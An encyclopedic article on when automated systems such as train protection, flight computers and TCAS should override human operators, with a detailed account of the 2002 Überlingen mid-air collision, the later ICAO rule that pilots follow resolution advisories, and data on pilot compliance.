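# When automated systems should override human operators in safety-critical control

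## What it means for a machine to override an operator

Many vehicles and industrial plants have equipment that can act against the operator's decision, or when the operator has done nothing. Automatic train protection (ATP) brakes a train when its driver exceeds the permitted speed or would pass a stop signal. Flight computers on some airliners keep the pilot from flying outside preset limits, and some combat aircraft pull up on their own when the pilot does not respond to a warning of high ground. Engineers and regulators have argued for decades over when a machine should have this power. The same question now arises for AI systems that control vehicles, plants or weapons.

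An override occurs when a machine replaces or blocks an operator's action, or takes an action the operator failed to take. The operator is the person in direct control, such as a pilot, a driver or an air traffic controller.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

Authority is the power to have one's decision carried out. It differs from ability, which is the capacity to decide and act well, and from responsibility, which means having to answer for the result. A driver who has dozed off at the wheel still has full authority over the car and will probably bear the blame for a crash, but for those seconds has no ability at all. ATP has authority over the brakes and ability within one narrow task. It has no responsibility, which falls on the people who built, approved and maintain it. (A machine "decides" only in the sense that its program produces one output and not another. It has authority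 when that output moves the brakes or the rudder.)

Final authority is the power to determine what happens when the operator's and the machine's actions conflict. How much work a machine does is a poor guide to whether it has this power. An autopilot may fly an airliner for hours, but the pilot keeps final authority because he or she can disconnect it with a switch. Automatic train protection (ATP) doesn't intervene on most journeys, but it has final authority because it applies the brakes when it conflicts with the driver.

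In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, an engineering paper on driver assistance, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) warn against inferring responsibility from authority. If an emergency left the operator almost no time to decide and act, they write, it may be unwise to blame that person merely because the design gave a human full authority. Giving someone authority does not give them the ability to use it. The same is true of machines, so an operator's failure is not by itself a reason to trust the equipment.

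### From information to full control

Designers can place a machine nearer to the controls or further from them.

| Role of the machine | What the machine does | What remains for the operator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Shows the state of the vehicle and its surroundings | Noticing the danger, choosing a response, acting | A cockpit map that colours terrain by its height relative to the aircraft |
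| Warning | Signals a danger, sometimes with the action to take | Deciding whether to respond, and acting | A "pull up" alert before high ground |
| Soft override | Acts on the controls but yields to deliberate effort | Defeating the action by pushing harder or pressing a switch | A steering wheel that stiffens against an unsafe lane change |
| Hard override | Acts on the controls in a way the operator cannot cancel while it lasts | Nothing, until the action ends | Steering that ignores the driver's input for a short time |
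| Full control | Performs the whole task | No part in moment-to-moment control | A vehicle without a driver |

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS, or ACAS in international usage) is a warning system, although its messages take the form of commands. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) divides its work into four functions. TCAS gathers information by interrogating the radio transponders of nearby aircraft, analyses their range and altitude to find a threat, and selects a climb or a descent, which it announces to the pilot as a resolution advisory (RA). The pilot performs the fourth function by flying the manoeuvre. A rule can still give such a machine authority: if regulations oblige pilots to obey the RA, the machine's choice prevails even though it does not operate the controls. The importance of this arrangement became clear after the mid-air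 collision over Überlingen in 2002.

Scales that rank machines by how much control they take from the human go back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people and computers share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Inagaki reproduces a later ten-level version. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it executes the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before execution. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the human. Inagaki and two colleagues added a level 6.5, at which the machine announces an action and immediately carries it out. They meant it for emergencies in which there is no time for a veto but an unexplained movement of the controls could confuse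 the crew.

These levels depend on whether the human can stop an action before it begins and whether the human is told about it, but not on whether the human can defeat the action once it is under way. A steering wheel that stiffens and one that stops responding could therefore both be level 7, although they are very different for the driver. The distinction between soft and hard overrides separates them. A single device can also change levels within seconds. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on combat aircraft first warns the pilot to pull up, then takes control and flies the recovery unless the pilot pulls up hard. Inagaki classifies this change as a move from level 4 to level 6.

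### Supplying an action and blocking one

Inagaki and Sheridan base their analysis on two driving situations. In the first, the vehicle ahead slows sharply and the driver, distracted, has not braked. The computer monitors the traffic, and when it classifies the situation as unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking. If not, it can sound a warning or apply the brakes. In the second, the driver is about to steer into the next lane without having noticed a faster car coming up from behind. The computer first monitors the driver for signs of an intended lane change, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks the lane. It can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel, or temporarily ignore the steering input.

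Automatic braking supplies an action that the operator omitted. The distracted driver has not decided to keep going, so "overruling" is a slightly odd word for it. Stopping the lane change, however, blocks something the driver has chosen to do. A car can reliably detect whether a foot is on the brake, but it has to infer an intention to change lanes early and from indirect signs, and Inagaki and Sheridan expect more mistakes there. The same intervention can also fall into either category. A train driver who overlooks a stop signal has omitted to brake, while one who misreads it as permission to proceed has chosen to continue, but ATP responds the same way to both.

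Either kind of override can go wrong in two ways. A wrong intervention overrides the operator when the operator's course was safe. If a car brakes hard on a clear road, for example, the vehicle behind may run into it. A missed intervention is a failure to override when the operator's course was unsafe. Inagaki and Sheridan also distinguish help that is merely unnecessary, as when the computer brakes for a driver who is already braking and who feels at most a stronger deceleration than expected. Designers can usually reduce missed interventions by lowering the alarm threshold, but this produces more wrong ones. They observe that engineers tend to prefer this trade-off. No single threshold will satisfy all drivers, because people of different skill judge the same gap in traffic differently.

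The harm done by a wrong intervention depends heavily on whether the system has a safe state, meaning a condition it can be put in immediately with little harm. A stopped train is in a safe state, so braking needlessly mostly causes delay. An aircraft in flight has no comparable state because it cannot stop, and a mistaken climb may carry it towards other traffic. A car is between the two, since stopping is often safe but sometimes dangerous in a fast lane. ATP has the further advantage of being a fixed protection system, a machine with one specified safety function and a limited set of actions, so its designers can list in advance nearly everything it might do to a train.

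### The doctrine of human final authority

A long-standing principle in aviation is that the human must keep final authority over the machine. Inagaki traces it to Charles Billings of NASA's Ames Research Center and to David Woods, whose paper on the subject appeared in Norman and Orlady's *Flight deck automation* (1989), the proceedings of a workshop that NASA organised with the US aviation regulator and the industry. Billings's *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) begins its list of principles with the statement that the human operator must be in command, and most of the others follow from it. To command, pilots must take an active part in the flight, and for that they need information, including about the automation. The automation must therefore behave predictably enough for pilots to notice when it departs from normal.

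Billings argued that pilots and controllers are responsible for safety and so need the authority to maintain it. Automation fails, and digital equipment fails in ways that nobody predicted, so someone has to detect the failure and carry on safely until the equipment recovers. A machine that can override the pilot could obstruct this work. Billings also pointed to events that no designer had planned for, such as the catastrophic engine failure of a DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989, and argued that people can reason by analogy in new situations where computers cannot. Automation that bypasses the crew also makes them less involved in the flight and so worse at taking over.

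Some of these reasons have limits. The argument from responsibility bases the design on the law, which legislators can change. The argument from human flexibility is strong when the crew has minutes to work on a strange problem, but weak when it has two seconds to deal with a familiar one. Billings in effect conceded this, writing that automation must do the task if people may be unable to do it in the time available. He also wanted machines to monitor pilots and suggested that they query critical orders before executing them. One order he considered almost certainly a mistake was closing the fuel valves on both engines of a twin-engined airliner in flight, which crews had done at least twice. Asking for confirmation is a mild soft override, so the doctrine allows overrides if the operator can make the final decision. It rules out hard overrides, or at least demands very strong proof to justify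 them. Billings held that before aviation could consider another view, designers would have to prove conclusively that their systems had no such inadequacies and would not fail, a standard that no pilot could meet either.

The doctrine also has legal forms. Billings describes US federal regulations as giving the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority so that he or she can meet the ultimate responsibility for the flight. Article 13 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, says that every driver shall "in all circumstances have his vehicle under control". Inagaki and Sheridan quote this wording from a text that includes the 2006 amendments. They point out that if the human must always be in control, automatic emergency braking is impermissible, because the machine analyses the situation, selects the action and carries it out. They still regard such braking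 as indispensable. Unlike the pilot's rule, which confers a power, the treaty imposes a duty, and a driver who has not noticed the car ahead stopping is arguably in breach of that duty before the machine does anything.

Inagaki proposes that final authority should instead pass back and forth between human and machine as the situation requires. His clearest case is an engine failure during the takeoff run. The crew should abandon the takeoff below a certain speed, called V1, and continue at or above it. Inagaki leaves the decision to the pilot far below V1, where there is time to think. He gives it to the computer very close to V1, where a pilot unsure whether the engine has really failed may hesitate until it is too late to stop safely. He adds that operators could approve such emergency actions beforehand, so that the machine would be carrying out an earlier human decision. This only partly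 answers Billings, because a pilot who approved an action before the flight may have good reason to object when the machine takes it.

### The argument for override

The argument for giving a machine final authority in some situation has four premises:

1. In that situation operators make fatal errors that the machine would not make.
2. A warning is not enough to prevent them.
3. The machine's wrong interventions cost less than its correct ones save.
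4. Giving the machine final authority creates no larger danger elsewhere.

All four conditions must hold for the same machine in the same situation, so it is not enough for trains to satisfy one and cars another.

It is easy to show that operators make fatal errors. They fail to notice something, misunderstand what they have noticed, or misjudge what will happen next. Inagaki and Sheridan add that an operator who understands the situation perfectly may still run out of time. It is harder to show that a machine would do better in the same situation. Fog that hides an obstacle from a driver may also hide it from a camera, in which case the machine fails too.

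The 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows that a warning can fail to prevent an accident even when the crew heeds it. As Inagaki recounts it, the crew had extended the speed brakes, panels that increase drag, to descend faster, and strayed into mountainous terrain after entering a wrong command in the flight computer. When the ground proximity warning sounded, the pilot pulled up at once and applied maximum thrust, but nobody retracted the speed brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the accident, and that it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and full thrust together. This override would have completed what the pilot was trying to do, so Cali lends little support to machines that block a pilot's intended action.

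Warnings have nevertheless achieved a great deal. Billings reports that accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground declined sharply after airliners began carrying ground proximity warnings in 1975, even though those devices only gave advice. How well a warning works depends largely on how much time it leaves and who receives it. Inagaki reports that a modern terrain warning comes 20 to 30 seconds before the predicted conflict, and that a resolution advisory (RA) comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, with the pilot expected to respond within five seconds. A car driver may get only a few seconds and has far less training than an airline pilot. The case against relying on a warning is therefore much stronger for cars than for airliners.

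Whether overriding operators does more good than harm depends partly on how often dangerous situations occur. Because they are rare, a machine that seldom misreads a safe situation can still intervene wrongly more often than rightly. Inagaki and Sheridan's model treats the probabilities of these errors separately, but the balance also depends on how much harm each error does. Braking a train to a halt unnecessarily does little harm, while a wrong intervention in an aircraft may be fatal.

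The hardest danger to measure is the danger an override creates when it is not acting, because it need not appear in any record of the machine's interventions. Billings describes alerting devices that airlines had installed as a backup and that crews, after years of dependable service, came to treat as their primary safeguard. In two takeoff accidents, to a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta Boeing 727 at Dallas, the crews had apparently not checked the configuration of their aircraft, and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission did not come. Those devices had no authority over the controls, but an override that operators trust could invite the same reliance, leading to accidents when it failed to act.

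## The Überlingen mid-air collision of 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet collided at almost 35,000 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people on board died. Less than a minute before the collision, a Swiss air traffic controller had ordered the passenger jet to descend. Seven seconds after that order, the jet's traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) commanded a climb. The crew followed the controller. The cargo jet's crew followed their own TCAS, which commanded a descent, so both aircraft descended.

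Most of the evidence comes from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the work of Germany's federal aircraft accident investigators. They recovered the flight data and cockpit voice recorders of both aircraft and the TCAS memory of one. (Times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.)

### How TCAS works

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers an interrogation from a ground radar with an identifying code and the aircraft's altitude. TCAS interrogates the transponders of other aircraft directly, without a ground station. The delay before a reply gives the other aircraft's distance, a directional antenna gives its bearing, and the reply contains its altitude. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the range as up to 40 nautical miles ahead, 15 behind and 20 to either side, and about 9,000 feet above and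 below.

The TCAS computer uses successive replies to work out how fast the distance between two aircraft is shrinking and how long remains until their closest approach. In its simplest form, this time is the distance divided by the closing speed. At 21:34:56 the two aircraft near Überlingen were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, which gives 36 seconds. TCAS uses time because distance alone is a poor measure of danger. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart may never meet if they are on parallel courses, but would close that distance in 25 seconds at 710 knots.

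Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when the time to closest approach falls below 48 seconds and the predicted height difference is too small. A voice announces "traffic, traffic". The pilots should look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but not manoeuvre yet, because the display is too imprecise and the other crew would not know about the manoeuvre. Below 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), a command to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers exchange messages so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

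The pilot then has five seconds to switch off the autopilot and begin a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, a fairly gentle manoeuvre. If the predicted gap remains too small, TCAS can strengthen the command to 2,500 feet per minute. Version 7, which both aircraft carried, could also reverse the direction of the command.

In 2002 TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground, so a controller learned of an RA only if a pilot reported it by radio.

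### The control room in Zurich

The aircraft were over Germany, in airspace that Germany had delegated to the control centre in Zurich. Two controllers were on the night shift. At about 21:15 one went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance. Management had tolerated this practice for years, though it appeared in no official procedure. The other controller was then in charge of all of Zurich's airspace, with one assistant who was not qualified to direct traffic.

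Technicians were changing the division of the upper airspace that night. They put the radar display into a fallback mode, which disabled the on-screen alert that two aircraft were about to come too close. The controller did not know the alert was off. The BFU calculated that it would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. At 21:23 the technicians also switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres, which nobody had warned. The backup telephone system then developed a fault. A second system manager and a technical expert were in the room and might have helped, but nobody had told the controller why they were there.

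A delayed Airbus then arrived for the small airport at Friedrichshafen. To guide it in, the controller had to use a second workstation, with a different radio frequency and a screen set to a different scale. He also tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen on the faulty line.

In May 2001 the same controller, working alone, had let two aircraft come too close. The BFU saw no reason to doubt his competence, but it identified the lack of a second controller to catch mistakes as a weakness in both events.

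### The last two minutes

A Boeing 757 cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels for DHL reached its cruising height of 36,000 feet at 21:29:50. Twenty-one seconds later, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona called Zurich air traffic control at the same height. The two aircraft were 64 nautical miles apart on tracks that crossed at right angles, and the controller did not notice the conflict. To keep them properly separated, he would have had to order the Tupolev to descend by 21:33:49.

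At 21:33:24 the neighbouring centre at Karlsruhe received a conflict alert on its own system. From 21:33:36 its controllers tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, getting first a busy signal and later a ringing tone. Zurich's main telephone system was working again by 21:34:37, but nobody had told the controller there, and he did not answer. Karlsruhe could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required its controllers to coordinate first with the controller responsible, whom they could not reach.

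The Tupolev's crew had already seen the Boeing on their TCAS display when it was about 27 nautical miles away. Five men were in the cockpit. The commander was flying from the left-hand seat, supervised by an instructor on the right, whom the BFU regarded as the pilot in command. Behind them sat a navigator, a flight engineer and a copilot with no duties on this flight. At 21:34:36 the commander said he could see the other aircraft, then added that the display showed a height difference of zero. On the Boeing, the copilot had just left his seat to go to the lavatory.

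Both crews received a traffic advisory at 21:34:42. At 21:34:49 the controller, who had finally seen the conflict, told the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet and to "expedite" because of crossing traffic. His transmission lasted almost eight seconds, and the instructor told the commander to descend before it ended. At 21:34:56, as the transmission finished and the commander pushed the control column forward, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

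The Boeing's captain disconnected the autopilot within two seconds and was soon descending at 1,500 feet per minute. On the Tupolev the copilot objected, "It says 'climb'." The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. "Descend?" the copilot asked. At 21:35:02 the commander pulled the column back and the descent stopped steepening. He may have been responding to TCAS, although the BFU thought he was only adjusting the rate of descent. A second later the controller, who had heard no reply to his first order, repeated it. The instructor acknowledged the order, which ended the discussion, and the commander pushed the column forward again.

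The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was actually ahead and to the left. He also gave its height as 36,000 feet, although it had already descended about 400 feet. Seeing the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and returned to the Airbus. At 21:35:19 the Boeing's pilots reported "TCAS descent". The BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, an appendix that aligns the cockpit recordings with the radio traffic, shows the Airbus calling Zurich on the other frequency at about the same moment. The controller did not hear the Boeing. Nobody in the room had heard an audible conflict alert at 21:35:00 either.

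By then TCAS had told the Boeing to increase its descent, and the captain had complied. At 21:35:24 it told the Tupolev to increase its climb. "It says 'climb'," the Tupolev's copilot repeated, while his aircraft was descending at about 1,800 feet per minute. The Boeing's copilot, back in his seat, urged the captain to "descend hard". Two seconds before the impact the Boeing's captain pushed his column fully forward, and in the last second the Tupolev's commander pulled his back. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, at 34,890 feet. The Boeing, carrying two pilots, lost most of its tail fin and crashed in a forest about 7 km away. The Tupolev broke up in the air with 60 passengers and nine crew on board.

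### Contradictory manuals and international rules

No crew should have to work out in half a minute whether a controller or a machine has final authority, but the documents that should have settled this beforehand conflicted. Under the operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, TCAS assisted pilots, who kept "full authority" over how to resolve a conflict. This is close to Billings's doctrine that the human operator must be in command. In a different document, mainly of technical specifications, ICAO warned that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an RA. The BFU criticised the operating procedures for not dealing with an RA that coincided with a controller's instruction. ICAO forbade controllers to interfere once a pilot had reported an RA, but at Überlingen the report came 23 seconds after the RA and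 the controller missed it.

The manufacturer's guide for pilots had the same flaw. It described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but a later chapter required pilots to follow an RA even when this meant departing from a controller's clearance. The FAA traces the word "backup" to planning documents of the 1970s, one of which added that the system must not interfere with air traffic control. By 1992 the main American pilots' union was asking Congress for "a system of last resort" whose commands pilots would have to obey. The wording affects whether the controller or TCAS should prevail. Because a backup is for use when the main system is absent, a pilot who can still hear the controller may reasonably think that the controller comes first, whereas a last resort takes over once it is triggered, regardless of the controller's instructions.

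The Tupolev's manual ranked looking out of the window and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and it described the response to a resolution advisory (RA) as a recommendation. The Boeing's crew had been trained with American material to follow the RA and never manoeuvre against it. The FAA concludes that both crews were following their training. This is only half true of the Tupolev's crew, because their manual also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an RA, and they could not obey that rule while putting the controller first.

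The Tupolev's crew had little experience with TCAS. Russia did not require it on domestic flights, and the airline had no simulator equipped with it. The commander had made twelve flights that year in regions where it was mandatory, the instructor four, and neither had ever had to respond to a real resolution advisory (RA). The Boeing's captain had practised RAs in a simulator the week before.

### Whether obeying the machine would have prevented the collision

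Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, analysed the accident with three TCAS simulations, using different sources of data. It found that the equipment had worked as designed and that the first pair of RAs would have produced a safe vertical separation if both crews had followed them accurately. One crew followed its RA promptly and, in the BFU's judgement, correctly, but still died in the collision.

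The BFU also found that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The recorded altitudes support this. The Boeing had been cruising at 36,005 feet, and the Tupolev had descended to 34,890 feet at impact. If the Boeing had stayed level, it would have passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev.

Each crew could follow either TCAS or air traffic control, which gives four possible outcomes:

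| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing keeps to its clearance and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | Safe separation, according to Eurocontrol's simulations | Roughly 800 feet apart |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Collision | About 1,100 feet apart |

The figure of 800 feet is a rough estimate, calculated as if the Tupolev had begun to climb five seconds after the RA and held 1,500 feet per minute until the two aircraft crossed.

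The aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed air traffic control. Because each crew followed a different authority, their safety depended on whether the two instructions happened to be compatible. The case is therefore much more direct evidence of the danger of having two authorities with no fixed precedence than it is evidence that TCAS gave better instructions than the controller.

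The two decisions were about equally reasonable. The aircraft were only about 50 feet apart in height, and TCAS sent the Boeing down because it was very slightly lower. The controller sent the Tupolev down, which also made sense because its flight plan data showed a descent to 35,000 feet a little later. TCAS was better at detecting the danger. Its traffic advisory came seven seconds before the controller's order, and he should have acted a full minute before he did. But a system can warn of danger without having authority over the response. The visual conflict alert that the technicians had disabled would have given the controller almost two more minutes and left the decision to him.

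One premise of the argument for override is that giving the machine final authority creates no larger danger elsewhere. At Überlingen, the danger came from giving TCAS authority over one crew but not the other. Without TCAS, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. A single accident cannot show that TCAS is harmful on balance, because it leaves out the collisions TCAS may have prevented. But the accident does show that the benefit of such a system depends on the rules for using it as well as on its calculations.

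### Why precedence should go to TCAS

A rule that the controller always prevails would also have prevented this accident, so the accident alone does not show that TCAS should prevail. The BFU gave the TCAS resolution advisory (RA) the highest priority because TCAS issues one only when the controller's separation of the aircraft has been insufficient or wrong. Until then the controller remains in charge. An RA is therefore a good reason to distrust the controller, but not a conclusive one, because a controller who has acted too late may still choose a workable solution, as this one did.

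A stronger reason is that TCAS has more current information. It recalculates the time to closest approach every second, while the radar picture in Zurich updated every twelve seconds. The controller could not have seen on his screen that the Boeing was descending until 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision. Even if he had realised that both aircraft were descending, the BFU doubted that he had time to compose an instruction that was certain to prevent the collision.

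TCAS also coordinates the two aircraft directly. A controller does this by voice, one crew at a time, and that method failed at several points that night. The Boeing's pilots were on the same frequency as the Tupolev and could have heard the order to descend, but the captain was busy flying alone and the copilot was out of his seat without a headset. The controller then missed the Boeing crew's own report. Because TCAS needs no ground equipment, the staff shortage, the missing alert and the dead telephones in Zurich did not affect it.

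The BFU accepted that giving the pilot the final decision was correct in principle, but added that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". This was certainly true at Überlingen. The night was moonless, and when the RAs came, the Boeing looked about as large from the Tupolev as a 2.3-millimetre object seen from one metre away. The crew could see its lights but could not judge its height or path by eye. The navigator did say that it was going to pass beneath them, which was a reason to climb, but nobody acted on the remark. Billings valued human operators for their ability to reason about situations that no designer had foreseen, but TCAS was designed for exactly this situation, in which two aircraft converge at the same height.

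The BFU's statement is too strong as a general rule, however. In daylight a crew may see that the other aircraft is no threat, and the Boeing's manual allowed pilots to disregard an RA if they had positively identified the traffic and no change of path was needed. Not manoeuvring in such a case is much less dangerous than manoeuvring opposite to the RA, because the other crew may be relying on the coordinated RA.

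The BFU wrote that TCAS makes sense only if crews all over the world rely on it and comply with its resolution advisories (RAs). A crew that follows its RA can still collide with an aircraft whose crew does not. The investigators therefore accepted only one procedure, which was to follow the RA at once and then report the manoeuvre to the controller. In October 2002 they recommended that ICAO give RAs priority over controllers' instructions, and ICAO tightened its rules the following year.

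### Why TCAS did not reverse its commands

Once the Tupolev was descending, the obvious remedy was to tell the Boeing to climb. Version 7 of TCAS could issue such a reversal, but only under four conditions, which the BFU lists:

1. The predicted distance at closest approach had to be greater in the new direction than in the original one, and greater than 100 feet.
2. The aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in height already, in the new direction. Here this meant that the Tupolev had to be more than 100 feet below the Boeing.
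3. At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first RA.
4. At least four seconds had to remain before the predicted collision.

The designers added these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made crews lose confidence in the system. According to the BFU, the conditions were not met. The time limits of nine and four seconds allowed a reversal between about 21:35:05 and 21:35:28, but the second condition, which concerns height, almost certainly failed. At 21:35:24 the aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate with less than 100 feet between them. The altitudes stored in the Tupolev's TCAS memory are in steps of 128 feet, which is too coarse to check the condition second by second. When two aircraft descend at nearly the same rate, the gap between them hardly grows, so requiring an existing gap can prevent a reversal when one is needed.

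TCAS instead strengthened its original command, instructing the Boeing's captain to increase his descent. When he obeyed, the height difference between the aircraft shrank. By then, following TCAS was increasing the danger, though the captain could not have known this.

Before the accident, engineers had already developed CP 112, a modification to TCAS's reversal logic. Eurocontrol simulated the encounter with CP 112 and found that TCAS would have reversed its commands, which would have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had followed the new one. A later version of TCAS allowed more reversals of this kind. The BFU did not list the reversal logic as a cause of the accident. Still, the simulation weakens any account that blames only the pilots who disobeyed TCAS, because better logic could have prevented the collision despite their disobedience.

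### The near-collision in Japan in 2001

Seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft had almost collided in the same way near the city of Yaizu. According to the FAA, a Boeing 747 was climbing and a DC-10 was cruising when a conflict alert appeared at the Tokyo control centre. The controller confused the two flight numbers and told the 747 to descend instead of the DC-10. Immediately after the 747 began its descent, its TCAS commanded a climb. The crew kept descending, as the controller had instructed, while the DC-10 descended in response to its own RA.

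The crews could see each other, and both took evasive action. The 747 dived abruptly to pass beneath the DC-10. The manoeuvre seriously injured seven passengers and two cabin attendants, out of more than 400 people on board.

The pilots' judgement saved them here, which is some evidence for letting the crew make the final decision when they can clearly see the other aircraft. Over Überlingen the pilots also tried to avoid each other by eye, but in darkness and only in the last two seconds. Both cases involved the same conflict of authority, with one crew descending on a controller's instruction and the other on a TCAS instruction. Japanese investigators spent several months preparing recommendations to ICAO that pilots should always comply with an RA, and issued them a few weeks after the collision at Überlingen.

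## The rule that pilots follow TCAS over air traffic control

In 2002, ICAO's operating procedures allowed pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority" in a conflict and did not specify whether a resolution advisory (RA) took priority over a controller's instruction. ICAO tightened the rule after Überlingen. According to Eurocontrol's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a safety study that cites the ICAO text, a pilot who receives an RA must follow it immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre against it. Pilots have five seconds to respond to the first RA and two and a half seconds to respond to any later one. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) adds that pilots must obey at once even if the RA contradicts a controller.

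The ban on manoeuvring against an RA is stricter than the duty to follow it. Pilots may decline to follow an RA if doing so would endanger the aircraft, but Eurocontrol gives no exception to the ban. A pilot who is told to climb but cannot do so safely may stay level but may not descend. Obeying the ban alone could have prevented the Überlingen collision. If the Tupolev's crew had levelled off while the Boeing descended, the aircraft would have passed several hundred feet apart.

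TCAS overrides people through a rule, since in most aircraft the pilot still flies the manoeuvre by hand. The rule takes the decision from the controller and most of it from the pilot, who must carry it out. A pilot can defeat the command by doing nothing, which is easier than pushing against a stiffened steering wheel. Only training, habit and the prospect of having to explain a refusal discourage pilots from doing so.

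### Exceptions and the controller's responsibility

Stall warnings, ground proximity warnings and warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift, take precedence over an RA. Eurocontrol notes that this order matters most below 2,500 feet above the ground. A pilot near the stall who pulls up to obey a climb command could lose control, and one who obeys a descend command near a hillside could hit it. ICAO fixed the order in advance, so the crew does not have to weigh one danger against another.

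The general exception for danger to the aircraft leaves more to judgement. Eurocontrol describes a Bombardier CRJ200 whose crew abandoned a landing because an Airbus A320 was taking off from the same runway. As the Airbus climbed towards them, TCAS instructed the Airbus to climb and the CRJ to descend. The CRJ's pilot could see the Airbus slightly below and to the left, and feared that descending would bring his aircraft too close to the ground, so he kept turning right. The aircraft came within 0.17 nautical miles and 260 feet of each other. His refusal arguably fell within the exception, because obeying would have replaced one collision risk with another.

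The ICAO rule requires pilots to follow an RA even when they can see the other aircraft, and it applies in all weather and every class of airspace. Eurocontrol explains that, in the seconds available, a pilot has little chance of telling whether the aircraft in view is the one that triggered the RA, or where it is heading. The United States, however, lets crews decline an RA if they have definitely identified the intruder by eye and can stay safely clear of it.

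Under ICAO's air traffic procedures, once an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an RA, or its pilot reports one, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. After a pilot reports an RA, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging the crew's report that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or their acceptance of a new one. Controllers cannot veto the manoeuvre, so it would make little sense to hold them answerable for it. But a controller who has not yet heard about an RA may keep giving instructions, as happened at Überlingen, and avoiding a collision then depends on the pilot knowing which command to obey.

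### How often pilots comply

The most detailed evidence on compliance comes from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022). Michalski and Drozdowski, two Eurocontrol analysts, used a year of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. An aircraft's transponder now sends details of each RA to the ground when a radar interrogates it. From these data they obtained 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, long enough for a pilot to react, and compared each aircraft's vertical speed after the RA with the speed TCAS required.

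The original method, Method A, uses only the vertical speed at a fixed moment. It classed 38% of resolution advisories as followed after eight seconds and 34% as flown in the opposite direction. Most of the pilots in that 34% almost certainly did not do what the Tupolev's crew did.

About 65% of the RAs were instructions to level off. The analysts found that aircraft climbing in such cases did so at an average of roughly 2,100 feet per minute. ICAO assumes that a pilot takes five seconds to react and then applies a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g, which reduces the climb rate by about 483 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the RA, the pilot has been acting for three seconds and has reduced the climb rate by about 1,450 feet per minute. The aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, so Method A can count a response that matches ICAO's assumptions as an opposite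 one.

After experts raised this problem, Michalski and Drozdowski devised Method B, which allows for the pilot's reaction time and for the aircraft's speed when the resolution advisory began. A response counts as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction.

| Response to the first RA | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
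|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 17% | 40% | 34% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The 12-second columns leave out RAs that had already ended. Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A may count too many opposite responses, but they want recordings from the aircraft before choosing between the methods. The case for Method B already looks strong, at least on opposite responses. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, seems to agree, since it planned to add Method B measures to its system for sharing flight data in 2025.

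Even by the lenient method, pilots flew almost half of all RAs imperfectly, and they did worse on the commands that matter most. When TCAS told them to climb or descend, no more than about a third were following the command after eight seconds by either method. The clearest test is the 38 cases in which the aircraft was in level flight, so the pilot had no existing climb or descent to reverse. Eight seconds after the RA, two pilots were following it, 11 were responding weakly, one was going the wrong way, and 24 had made no change large enough to measure. The sample is small, and the radar software smooths altitude data, which can make a manoeuvre appear late. However, as Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's going on up there?* (2020) points out, the eight seconds are counted from when the RA reaches the ground, so pilots may have had as many as eleven.

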